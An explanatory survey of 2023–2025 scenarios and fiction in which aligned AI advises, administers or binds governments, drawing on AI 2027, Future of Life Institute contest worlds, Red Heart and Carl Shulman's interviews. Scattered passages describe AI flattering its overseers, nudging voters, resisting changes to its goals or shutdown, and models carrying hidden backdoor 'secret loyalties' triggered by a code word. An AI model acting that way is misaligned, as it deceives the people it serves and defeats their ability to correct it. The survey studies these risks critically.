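# Scenarios of 2023 to 2025 in which aligned AI takes over functions of government

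## What these scenarios are and how to read them

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, written to make a forecast concrete enough to criticise. Between 2023 and 2025, forecasters, AI executives and novelists published a number of these stories, and some looser works of the same kind, about artificial intelligence and government. In some, an AI advises leaders, while in others it runs the administration or enforces a treaty that no human can override. The AI in these stories does roughly what its makers intended, and it comes to steer policy because people delegate the work to it.

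The most detailed of them comes from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, who follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month until it builds superintelligence, and then give the story two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Superintelligence means an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. (*AI 2027* sets the bar at every cognitive task.)

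### Alignment and the chain of command

An aligned AI is one whose goals match what its designers intended. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats the alignment problem as solved once a known method makes AI systems share "their developer's goals", even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback. This definition does not address whether those goals are acceptable to anyone else.

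Companies try to give a model their intentions by training it to follow a model specification, or Spec, which is a written document of goals, rules and principles. OpenAI uses that name and Anthropic calls its document a Constitution, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out in the notes to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, other AI systems help train the model until it has memorised the Spec and can reason about it. It is much harder to find out whether the training has worked. A model that passes every test may have absorbed the Spec, but it may also be following the Spec temporarily, as a means to another goal, or only in situations that resemble its training. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that researchers cannot rule out these possibilities. Scenarios about aligned AI in government either assume that the training worked or describe how it came to work.

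A Spec may also set a chain of command, which ranks the people or bodies whose instructions the AI follows. Suppose that eight weeks before an election, a president's office tells the government's AI to draft an order postponing the vote. If the AI was trained on a Spec that puts the president at the top of the chain, it drafts the order. If another company trained the AI on a Spec that puts the constitution and the courts above the president, it declines. Both systems are aligned, because each does what its designers intended. Further progress in alignment research would not tell a country which of the two it should want. That choice is made by whoever writes the Spec or can amend it, which in *AI 2027* is eventually a small Oversight Committee of company executives and US officials.

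### Where the idea comes from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied two of the concepts behind these stories. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would each be a singleton. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the "sovereign". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, distinguishes an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign, which acts on its own in the world in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives. The physicist Max Tegmark listed twelve outcomes in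 *Life 3.0* (2017), several of which have a powerful and well-meaning AI in charge. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, briefly describes each one. A "Benevolent Dictator" openly runs society under strict rules, a "Protector God" looks after people while hiding so well that many doubt it exists, and a "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone building a second superintelligence. In 2023 two computer scientists, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, reduced the possibilities to five, including a happy one called "Singularia".

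*Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, is modelled on Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five possible worlds in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI remains a tool and changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for the better and for the worse respectively. In "Paperclipalypse", it wipes humanity out. In "Singularia", AIs improve themselves without needing human data or hardware and behave towards people "like benevolent gods", either because someone designed them carefully or as a by-product of their human origins. Aaronson and Barak add that if we knew we were heading there, regulation would presumably be superfluous, except perhaps to speed things up.

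That remark shows how little one can learn about government from a list of endings. Nobody in Singularia appoints the gods, and the essay leaves open whether anyone could dismiss them. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion page *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* complained that it is "just a list of outcomes" and gives very little insight for actual work on AI. This is a bit harsh, since Aaronson and Barak set out only to make assumptions explicit and declined to assign probabilities. Tegmark likewise asked readers to vote on which of his futures they would prefer, and said in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, that he really doesn't like being asked what will happen. Others have supplied odds anyway. On the Metaculus forecasting question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024),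 245 forecasters had by August 2025 put Singularia at 18.3%, behind Futurama at 29.9% and AI-Dystopia at 26.3%. Nobody can score those numbers before 2050, and the 18.3% covers every route to a world of benevolent AI, including routes no one has thought of. The scenarios of 2023 to 2025 differ from these earlier lists mainly by describing how an outcome comes about.

### Three roles and four questions

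An AI can hold three kinds of role in government. In an advisory role, it recommends and humans decide. For example, a finance minister might ask which of two tax plans will raise more money, then choose one to take to cabinet. In an administrative role, the AI carries out the work of government under human orders. It might assess every tax return, pay refunds and open audits, but it stops if the minister tells it to. In a binding role, the AI can refuse or enforce a decision even if humans later order otherwise. For example, two rival states might have an AI enforce an arms-control treaty and build it so that neither president can stop it. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* gives aligned AI the final say over force and treaties and leaves day-to-day government to people.

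These roles correspond loosely to Bostrom's oracle, genie and sovereign. His warning that the line between a genie and a sovereign is fine, and that more or less any of the castes could emulate the others, also applies here. An adviser whose recommendations a cabinet always adopts in effect governs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers are at first sceptical of advice from a model called Agent-3, but come to defer to it as it builds up a strong record on short-term decisions. That record is much weaker evidence of how well it would advise on a thirty-year pension reform. In the story, the model gives less useful help where the effects of a decision are hard to evaluate, because it tends to flatter.

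The need for speed also favors giving AIs more autonomy. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a daily check-in with an AI would be little burden on its overseers, but having to understand and approve every allocation of its resources could be prohibitively slow, perhaps slow enough that closely supervised AIs would lose out to more autonomous ones. A ministry that started with an AI adviser could end up with an AI administrator without ever debating the change.

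The roles can't simply be ranked from safe to dangerous, though. An administrative AI obeys even orders that human officials would have stalled on. Aaronson and Barak count this among the harms of AI-Dystopia, where AI takes away humans' ability "to refuse or subvert orders", which they call a central tool against oppression. The AI that refuses to postpone the election has a binding role on that one matter, and most voters would welcome that, but they would be less pleased if it refused to carry out a law that their parliament had properly passed. Unless it is designed with great care, any safeguard that stops a bad ruler from commanding an AI will also stop a good one from correcting it.

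Four questions help to sort one story from another.

1. By what steps does the AI gain its role? Laws, contracts, appointments and emergencies each leave a different trail, and a writer who jumps from a clever assistant to a machine that runs the treasury has skipped the interesting part.
2. Who can command it? The answer lies at the top of the chain of command, and also with whoever can rewrite the Spec.
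3. What consent was given? It matters who agreed, whether they could have said no, and what they knew at the time.
4. Can the arrangement be undone? Lock-in is a distribution of power that can no longer be changed. Bostrom explains why a single world order runs a special risk of it. When one state among many goes bad, rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its neighbours may serve as an example for reformers. None of that happens in a bad singleton, which might, he thought, be "perpetually stable".

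The third question concerns legitimacy, which gives people good reason to accept being ruled. One source is consent, which people can give in a referendum or through representatives they can vote out. Another is fair procedure. The loser of a lawsuit may accept the verdict because the judge heard both sides and applied the same law to each. The third is results, since a regime that keeps people safe and fed gives them some reason to put up with it, however it came to power. Elected governments usually claim some of each. A superintelligent administration might get better results than any human one without anyone having voted for it, so it could have legitimacy from one source and lack it from another. In Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator scenario, for example, most people think well of the AI that rules them, but approval is weaker than consent if withdrawing it changes nothing. His Protector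 God has even less claim to consent, because people can't agree to a ruler whose existence they doubt. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same test to human rulers. They would count it as subverting democracy if the Oversight Committee hid the extent of its power behind a web of lies and permanently denied people access to honest superintelligent AI.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

Writing a future down step by step forces the writer to check that the steps fit together. The Centre for Future Generations did this systematically. Its team picked nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research, whether the United States and China have launched huge rival projects, and whether at least twenty countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement. These conditions allow 512 combinations. The team checked the conditions in pairs and triplets, discarded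 combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. For example, it rejected an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would probably not make AI a national-security priority unless AI was accelerating its own development.

A reader may doubt this assumption, since governments have raced over technologies that could not improve themselves. But it is stated openly, so readers can challenge it, and they would not have found it in a vaguer forecast. The same goes for stories about AI in government. The sentence "the AI enforces the treaty" leaves many assumptions unstated, such as who inspects the data centres, who built the chips and what happens when one side cheats. A dated narrative makes at least some of them explicit.

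How often something happens in a set of scenarios is no guide to how often it would happen in the world. The Centre for Future Generations describes its scenarios as "not predictive" and deliberately gives no likelihoods. It dropped one combination, powerful freely downloadable models without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers.

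*AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy, and its team put more work into this than most, running about 25 tabletop exercises and gathering comments from over 100 people. Even so, they present the result as one of many possible futures. They regard their account as substantially less grounded after 2026, when it stops resting on straight-line extrapolation. They chose 2027 as their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The slowdown ending, in which the AI is aligned, calls for further caution. The team wrote the race ending first, without steering it towards any particular result. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and they found it harder because they were trying to reach a good result from a difficult start. Their success is decent evidence that some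 path to a good outcome exists, but weak evidence that events would follow it.

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a reader finds each step of a ten-step story 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that every step so far has happened is 64% after two steps, 33% after five and about 11% after ten. The result is also very sensitive to the estimate for each step. At 90% a step the whole story has a 35% chance, and at 70% it has a 3% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether "the president signs the order" is 70% or 90% likely, yet using one figure rather than the other for all ten steps changes the total by a factor of twelve.

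The 11% is the chance of that exact story, and a broader claim can be far more likely than any one story that illustrates it. If five routes to government by AI each had an 11% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them happens would be a little over half. A reader who finds a scenario's seventh step far-fetched has reason to doubt only the stories that need that step. The steps worth arguing over are the ones nearly every route shares, such as the point at which a group of people first gives an AI authority that they cannot easily take back.

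## Fictional worlds: the Future of Life Institute's 2045 contest and the novel Red Heart

Some of the earliest of these stories were contest entries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, thought that films and books about the future were overwhelmingly dystopian. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for worlds with advanced AI that people would want to live in. According to its *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries entered and 20 reached the final. The judges chose the winners in 2022. The institute then interviewed the makers of eight winning worlds for a podcast series, *Imagine a World*, which opened in September 2023 with the episode *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?*

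### Endings fixed in advance

Every entry had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The rules also required a world that AGI is changing sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady if uneasy balance of power, and India, Africa and South America are rising. Humanity has avoided big wars and worldwide disasters, the world is not a dystopia, and people have good reason for hope.

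These rules exclude three of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, those in which progress stalls, AI serves oppression or AI wipes out humanity. They also exclude a victory by whichever country or company reaches superintelligence first. Entrants had to start from a good ending and work out what might have produced it. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* described this as telling "the most realistic possible story under a set of unrealistic constraints". Another entrant told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it did in the entrant's own story and for people to handle it well enough to survive. The entries are therefore best read as entrants' views on what a good outcome would require, not as evidence of how likely one is.

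### Computing Counsel

In Computing Counsel, a third-place entry by three friends, AIs advise individuals, whereas Carl Shulman's 2024 account of AI advice is about governments. Each person is at the centre of a group of AI advisers that the podcast's host calls a parliament. Mark L., a machine learning expert on the team, explains in the episode *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?* that people are no longer needed for most intellectual work. They stay "at the helm" because of how the AIs were built and what the AIs care about.

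The AIs in this role only advise. Someone whose AIs suggest moving to Lisbon can ignore them, and nobody else has to move. But when a finance minister takes bad advice, millions of people have to live with the result. Giving everyone a loyal adviser also doesn't settle what happens when two people's advisers recommend opposite things, and most of politics is about such conflicts.

People who have lost their jobs to AI are angry at it at first. But over many years everyone's adviser helps them in small ways, and by 2045 the public regards the AIs as persons who deserve consideration. This is a believable account of how trust forms, but it does little to show that the trust is deserved, since a flatterer would win people over in the same way. A similar risk appears in the same world's AI-generated art, which becomes so well fitted to each viewer that some can't stop watching, a condition the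 team calls art paralysis syndrome. Mark L. got the idea from reports of people who played a video game until they died. An adviser that faithfully serves a person's desires offers little protection if another system has been shaping those desires.

Mark L. was also able to compare his timeline with events. The backlash he had predicted against AI art came sooner and was more intense than he expected, and he admitted that he had "failed to simulate the intensity of the emotions". He may also have underestimated the anger of displaced workers, and his story depends on that anger fading.

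### Peace Through Prophecy

In Jackson Wagner's Peace Through Prophecy, which won a second prize, AI does much more of the work of government. The story starts in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate paperwork. Most provinces stop at modest reforms, but a few use AI models to adjust certain tax rates as conditions change, or combine AI with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The experiments go better than anyone expected, and competing cities and countries copy them to get the same growth.

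The United States goes furthest. People still elect representatives, but Congress no longer passes laws or budgets directly. It debates the make-up of an index that combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders then bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index. If they expect it to stand at 104 in five years with a housing bill and at 102 without it, the bill becomes law automatically, provided that it is easy to understand, respects rights and meets a few other basic limits. This system, in which politicians set the goals and betting markets are used to choose the means, is called futarchy.

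Traders make most of the decisions in this America, and AI makes their research cheaper, so it isn't quite government by AI. But it raises the same difficulty about who can say no. Suppose the market expects a bill that closes rural hospitals to raise GDP enough to outweigh the loss of life expectancy. A member of Congress who objects can try to give life expectancy more weight, but this would also change how every other bill is scored. Anything the index leaves out, such as a town's attachment to its hospital, counts only if it affects something the index includes. A commenter under Wagner's post cited Vaintrob's 2021 essay *Issues with Futarchy*, which concluded that the effective altruism community should not spend resources on promoting futarchy.

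Wagner attributes Americans' acceptance of this to competition and a snowball effect in which each reform makes the next one easier. For example, a new prediction market might recommend replacing the electoral college with a national popular vote. Competition could explain why a country would want the system, but it explains less well why members of Congress would give up their own power. The US Constitution requires both houses to pass a bill, so the change would need either an amendment, which three-quarters of the states would have to ratify, or a Congress that promised to approve whatever the market favoured. In the second case, Congress could take its power back at any time, so the arrangement would be much easier to undo than it looks.

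AI does worse at diplomacy. In 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture. Each side's systems react to the other's moves, and for about a day both countries wrongly believe they are being invaded, until high-level talks calm the situation. Wagner calls this the Flash Crash War, after the stock market crash of 2010, and notes that misaligned AI did not strictly cause it. Each system could have done roughly what its makers intended, and the danger came from how fast the systems reacted to one another.

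The scare leads to a treaty, the Delhi Accords of 2040. Governments nationalise the leading AI laboratories and merge them into a single project on alignment. They also take over chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research, and cap inequality and economic growth. The public can still use AI of near-human ability, while the most advanced systems stay inside secure laboratories. Wagner describes the Accords as provisional while humanity works out how to build superintelligence safely. But it is hard to see who could then force the project to give up its monopoly, since the treaty would have removed every rival.

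Wagner has governments use weaker AI to reform themselves before superintelligence arrives. A more common plan in his circles is to build an aligned superintelligence first and use it to stop dangerous rivals from emerging. He calls this "a decent Plan A", but thinks today's governments are too clumsy to develop AI safely, citing their response to covid-19. He concedes that better governance takes a long time to build and might be very helpful in 2070 but not by 2030. If superintelligence arrived on the schedule in *AI 2027*, there would be no time for these reforms.

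### Core Central

Seven Cambridge researchers wrote Core Central, which won second prize in the Future of Life Institute's contest, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of their institutions, announced in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Two of them, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, discuss it in the Institute's *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*. Their AGI is one system with many semi-independent parts. The top part, also called Core Central, oversees other cores that look after health, education, the economy or a particular continent. Below those, smaller parts deal with individual people. The team compares the system to an octopus, whose arms do much of their own thinking.

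Burden and Shevlin want a single AGI because they fear that people might be caught in a struggle between two very powerful systems that both meant well but had slightly different values, over which could help humanity best. The drawback is that a country that distrusts the single system has no rival AI to appeal to for a second opinion.

Governments adopt the system because it works. It helps analyse legislation, takes part in official decisions, and looks for choices that are fair to all the countries using it. Living standards rise where governments adopt it, and neighbours who had held back see this and join. By 2043, every government in the world has joined. One of the two authors says it is very hard for a leader to go against such gains, then adds that there is "a bit of a power disparity" here that he still isn't sure how he feels about.

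He is right to be uneasy. The benefits might persuade an elected leader seeking re-election, but the team also expects dictators to lose their unchecked power in this world. A dictator who foresaw this would have a strong reason to keep the system out, even if it raised living standards, yet every dictator in the scenario lets it in.

Core Central collects a lot of data about citizens so that it can take everyone's needs into account, and the story includes some political leaks. The authors assumed that people could opt out, and that the system would use techniques that hide individuals within the totals. They also say that people who opt in might get more benefits, which would create "quite a lot of incentive" to do so. One author had been teaching a course on privacy, and his students, some of them schoolteachers, reported that teenagers would rather be tracked than pay a dollar for an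 app. That motive is plausible, but it also suggests that people might opt in without much thought.

The public finally votes in 2045 on whether to merge all countries into one. Asked what this would change, one author compares it to the EU becoming a federation, with much of the work already done. The timing is convenient because the contest rules required a balance between the great powers, and formally there still is one until the votes are counted, although all of them already rely on the same AI. Voters could reject the merger, but every ministry would presumably go on using the system. The AI has also had some influence on voters, since the authors say that it is always trying to nudge the world towards unity, and that some of its actions might be unpopular at first but lead society to accept its longer view. A vote held after years of this is weaker evidence of consent than one held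 before the system arrived. Some people in the story still want independent local AIs, even less intelligent ones, and the authors leave their complaint for later.

It's even harder to see who could correct the AI. A body called the Preservation and Alignment Organization, in which about 10,000 people work alongside parts of the system, watches for cores that go astray. Core Central would probably treat such a core like a cancer and remove it, or perhaps find it a new job. If an education core took up gardening, the harm might be small, but nobody could be sure that it would stop there. These safeguards protect whatever goals the system began with, including any mistakes its designers made. As one of the authors explains, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing it, and the organization can't be responsible for getting the goals right in the first place. The authors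 point out an omission of their own. They never included a value for the AIs, so Core Central might not object to destroying part of itself.

### Red Heart

Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* (2025) is a spy thriller in which Chen Bai poses as an alignment expert to get into a secret Chinese government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou and pass its research to the CIA. There he finds Yunna, the world's first AGI. According to the publisher's description on Corrections Bookstore's page for the novel, he expected a terrible weapon, but her abilities seem to promise a harmonious future. The novel's technical subject is corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction from the people in charge of it. Harms also works on corrigibility outside fiction. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, describes his aim as training AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral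 values or harmlessness goals added. Harms thinks current training rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down, whatever else their makers are trying to teach them.

An AI with no values of its own is only as good as the people who command it. Bayesian Investor's review *Red Heart* (2025) says the novel mostly puts a good story ahead of serious analysis. The LessWrong copy, *Book review*, praises its depiction of corrigibility but finds its treatment of an AI with several masters "frustratingly brief". The reviewer adds that the story implies, "without much justification", that we might have to give up on letting a large number of people influence the leading AI. *I read Red Heart and I heart it* calls the plot a doomsday scenario and finds it more believable than *AI 2027*, while *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms* credits Harms with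 avoiding both of the obvious endings, "utopia" and "everyone dies", in a story about well-meaning people under too many pressures.

### Daily life and the missing years

Each team in the contest wrote two pieces of up to 1,000 words each about a day in somebody's life, but had no more than 250 words to explain how AGI had stayed safe. This format helps to explain what fiction does well here, which is to give people reasons for accepting AI. A forecaster can leave those reasons out and write only that adoption rose to 80%. In these worlds the reasons are ordinary: the adviser was helpful, the neighbours were getting richer, the app was free. Nobody in them makes a deliberate decision to be governed by a machine, which is probably realistic.

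The transition gets much less attention. In Core Central it depends on a technique called intent analysis, which lets people inspect how an AI plans to reach its goal. Burden and Shevlin illustrate this with a story about an AI that is told to remove unlicensed music and starts deleting songs from people's memories. Anyone who could read the plan would stop it. But they accept that an AI might deceive itself about its intentions, and that nobody yet knows how to build such a tool. The team's AGI appears around 2040, which means every government on Earth adopts it within about three years, whereas Switzerland took 57 years to join the United Nations.

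## Carl Shulman's 2024 account of governments advised by AI

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work has influenced how leaders in AI picture the future, has explained in detail why governments would come to rely on AI advice. He did so in a two-part interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The first part, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), came out on 27 June, and *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* followed on 5 July. Shulman reasons from incentives instead of telling a story with a plot and dates, as the contest entries do. He supposes that AI can do nearly all mental work and that people can make an AI honest and confirm that it is, then asks what those in power would do.

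### Why leaders would listen

Shulman expects AI to have its largest effect on mental work, which politicians, civil servants, journalists and voters all do. He thinks the relative gain could be larger in politics than in chemistry. Chemists can eventually settle an argument by seeing whether a technology works, whereas evidence seldom settles what another state intends or what a new law will do, which lets people with a stake in the answer shape what others believe. For example, the best estimate might be that a neighbouring state is 70% likely to invade, but one camp treats invasion as certain and another dismisses it. A government that is certain might strike first and one that dismisses the risk does nothing, while one that accepts the 70% estimate might reinforce the border and keep talking. An AI adviser that reliably reported 70% would still leave a lot of uncertainty, but it would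 be a great improvement on both camps.

Such an adviser would earn trust through a record of forecasts. A model trained only on text from before 2022 can predict the events of 2022 and 2023, and anyone can then score its predictions. Small, repeated matters allow many such tests, since what happens next year to each of a million workers is a nearly independent case. But the world economy has only one history. If trainers reward a model for predicting the 2008 recession, they also teach it something about unemployment and health in the years after, so its later scores on those topics will overstate its skill. The record would therefore contain the most evidence on small questions and the least on the large ones that reach a cabinet.

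Shulman proposes a way to extend trust in AI to questions without a known answer. Researchers would collect rules of good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, and find out which ones improve an AI's answers where the truth is known. They would then hold the AI to those rules where it isn't. He wants the rules to be few and short, so that nobody can write the conclusions they want into them, and he wants researchers to test them on an AI that is trying to deceive. He mentions an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had GPT-4 write computer code with hidden flaws and tried out procedures for getting good code while letting no flaw through. "They didn't do it perfectly," he says, but they made some progress. However, a ministry can't test a pension reform the way programmers test code, by running it to see whether it works.

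Leaders could act on AI advice long before the public trusted it. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shulman points out that the top leadership in the United States or China could use AIs that political allies had built or that their own people had audited. A president who wants something done is usually short of people who are both expert and loyal, and AI would remove that shortage. Voters could come to trust the advice later, and Shulman thinks that even 5% of them choosing a party on an honest AI's advice could have an enormous political effect.

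Shulman argued, mostly in the first half of the interview, that a government that kept its country out of the AI economy would risk facing rivals whose economies had grown to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times the size of its own. Wiblin raised nuclear power, which many countries have restricted without much harm. Shulman answered that cheap electricity was never worth that much, and that no country lost the Cold War by building too few civilian reactors. He said holding back AI would take an agreement among all the great powers. He also compared keeping fixed election dates during such rapid growth to having a British prime minister who won office in 1800 still in office today.

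This argument supports automating factories more strongly than automating judgement. A country could let AI run its industry and leave foreign policy to diplomats, though its diplomats would then be slow compared with the pace of events. Shulman doubts that a legal requirement for human decisions would hold. According to Wiblin and Harris, he expects that the person in charge would "rubber stamp" whatever the AI recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign their subordinates' memos, and that pressure to drop the requirement would then grow.

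### The COVID-19 example

When Wiblin asked for a concrete case, Shulman went through the COVID-19 pandemic from beginning to end. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion. Experts already knew from the SARS and MERS outbreaks that coronaviruses were dangerous. He thinks spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. That figure is reasonable if the spending prevents the disaster, since a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion a year.

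In Wuhan, local officials may have tried to stop bad news from reaching their superiors. In Shulman's scenario, AIs working for the central government read the mixed reports and forecast the damage an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the country and the party's reputation. Other AIs advise the local officials on what the national interest requires, so an official who raises the alarm can point to the advice if anyone complains. Governments stop flights early, and AIs check whether contact tracing is good enough to contain the disease.

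In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test was faulty and late. An AI adviser that the leadership trusted would have forecast how the delay would hurt the president's chances of re-election and pressed him to overrule the agency. It would have made the same case about vaccines. In Shulman's view, Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished, should have spent at least ten times as much, and European countries that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. The adviser would have recommended challenge trials, which test a vaccine quickly by deliberately infecting volunteers. It would also have predicted who would slow the trials down, including commissions that did not work weekends, and proposed which official to replace. Later,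 a conservative's own AI would have mentioned that refusing vaccines was disproportionately killing conservative voters.

Shulman tells all this with hindsight, which makes every step look easier. A real adviser in January 2020 would have been weighing many alarming reports, and most such reports come to nothing. He replies that the people who understood vaccines best did tend to believe that much faster development was possible, but that politicians lacked a way to tell who those people were.

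Wiblin's sharpest objection is that politics is about power. In 2020, for example, the Democrats were running against Donald Trump and could have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answers that many activists and voters would find this horrible, and that sabotage helps a party only when the public blames the wrong people, which honest AI would make less likely. This is a fair reply, but it requires many voters to trust the AI, which his case for leaders adopting AI advice did not.

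Shulman counts it as a benefit that officials who follow the AI have cover if things go wrong, while a politician who rejects advice that everyone can read looks much worse after a failure. This gets timid people to act, even on bad advice. A regional health director who thinks it 60% likely that the AI has misread a local outbreak would still protect her career by going along with it. Officials would rarely override the AI, even when doing so might have shown that it was wrong.

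### Checking an adviser that someone else built

Shulman argues that good advice is useless to people who can't tell that it is good. In his example, a legislator asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and it recommends rules that happen to suit OpenAI.

Shulman's first answer is for rivals with similar technology. Computer scientists on the left and the right each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to find what it represents as true. If all the models give the same answer, voters who know nothing about computing have a reason to believe it, just as agreement among geologists of every religion is a reason to believe in plate tectonics. Watchdogs could check a billion claims cheaply, and newspapers could print "Truth-tracking AI says X" beside the claims of interested parties.

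Agreement between models is good evidence only if they would have made different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are wrong about 1% of the time when they agree. If each is wrong in half of the cases where the other is, they are wrong nearly 6% of the time when they agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and notes that model errors are also becoming harder to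 detect while people rely more on AI to check other AI.

These figures come from exam questions and older models, so they won't carry over directly to advice on sanctions or interest rates. Cross-checking can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining different models improved the overall results. But if a country's five parties consult five AIs, they get fewer than five independent opinions.

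Shulman finds the case of unequal rivals much harder. A state that is behind in AI cannot train an equal adviser, and the leading state may refuse to hand over its model because the model gives it the upper hand in negotiations. Even a full copy might not help, because its flaws could be hard to find. Russia and China cannot find every vulnerability in Windows, and a model could behave normally for years until someone gives it a particular phrase. Shulman imagines a contractor whose code word makes the US military's AI work for the contractor. A hidden disposition to serve one group while appearing to serve everyone is called a secret loyalty. Wiblin suggests that the two sides could share the training data, so that each could rebuild the model and compare. Shulman thinks this is too optimistic, since people have planted flaws even in open-source software, though more records give a cheater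 more chances to make a mistake.

He proposes instead that the weaker side use its AI to cross-examine the stronger one. Following an argument is often easier than finding it, so a trailing state might ask the leader's AI whether a proposed inspection scheme has loopholes and have its own AI check every step of the answer. He says only that this "might bridge the gap on some critical questions". Kim and colleagues found a reason for caution when they used some models to grade others. Graders overrated weaker models because they accepted mistakes they shared, and underrated stronger ones because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. The stronger models in that study couldn't explain their answers, as they could under Shulman's proposal. But an explanation helps most when each step can be checked, and few steps can be checked in a claim about what a foreign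 leader will do in five years.

Later writers mostly share Shulman's view that accuracy alone will not earn trust. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adopts the philosopher Edward Craig's requirement that a good informant also show a detectable sign that lets others judge when to rely on it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls for demonstrated competence, claims that others can test, honest conduct, and technical systems that record where information came from.

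In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber describes a possible success in which every government listens to AI advisers that share reliable methods. Each government knows that the others are hearing much the same thing, and becomes less tempted to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The obstacles he lists are that it might be too hard to confirm that the advice is wise, that AI companies have a motive to play down the dangers of AI, and that many groups will claim that their product is truthful, a practice he calls "truth-washing".

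### Police, armies and treaties

In Shulman's account, AI takes on a binding role when it replaces soldiers and police. He says democracies avoid coups partly because the losers of an election expect to be treated decently and to get another chance, and partly because soldiers and police may refuse to take part. Because automation removes the people who might refuse, he wants AI forces to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Otherwise a plotter would rewrite their rules before giving the orders.

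Shulman recalls that in several Latin American crises, the president stood on one side and congress on the other, the supreme court split or joined one of them, and the army ended up choosing. An AI army would also have to choose, or follow instructions that determine its choice. It would also have to tell a lawful change to its instructions from a coup that only looks lawful on paper. Shulman proposes settling as much as possible beforehand. Rival factions would jointly study how the AI behaves in many imagined crises, and a supermajority would approve its principles. He also suggests very fast judicial review and more frequent elections. Wiblin points out that changing the election schedule in the United States would probably take a constitutional amendment, and Shulman admits that such reforms face great inertia.

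Shulman says that keeping AI out of the armed forces altogether would come close to disarmament in a world with thousands or millions of robots for each person. He would welcome disarmament, but says a ban would need some force able to stop anyone who broke it.

The same problem of loyalty arises between states. If several countries build an AI together under a treaty, it has to keep to the treaty's terms even when one member wants otherwise. Shulman would most like an international deal to regulate the pace of development during the most dangerous period, when AI begins to automate AI research. His second choice is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. He thinks a close race among companies would be worst. He opposed the 2023 call for a six-month pause because he thought extra time would be much more useful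 later and a voluntary pause would give influence to the least cautious companies. He would view a binding agreement among all the great powers differently.

### Locking in values

Shulman expects AI, on balance, to bring people closer to the truth, but he says it could make things much better or much worse. Few people would buy a service that promised to lie to them, and even the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means truth. More people might ask an assistant to help them keep their faith or their good political values, and the assistant might begin by discouraging them from thinking about how it works.

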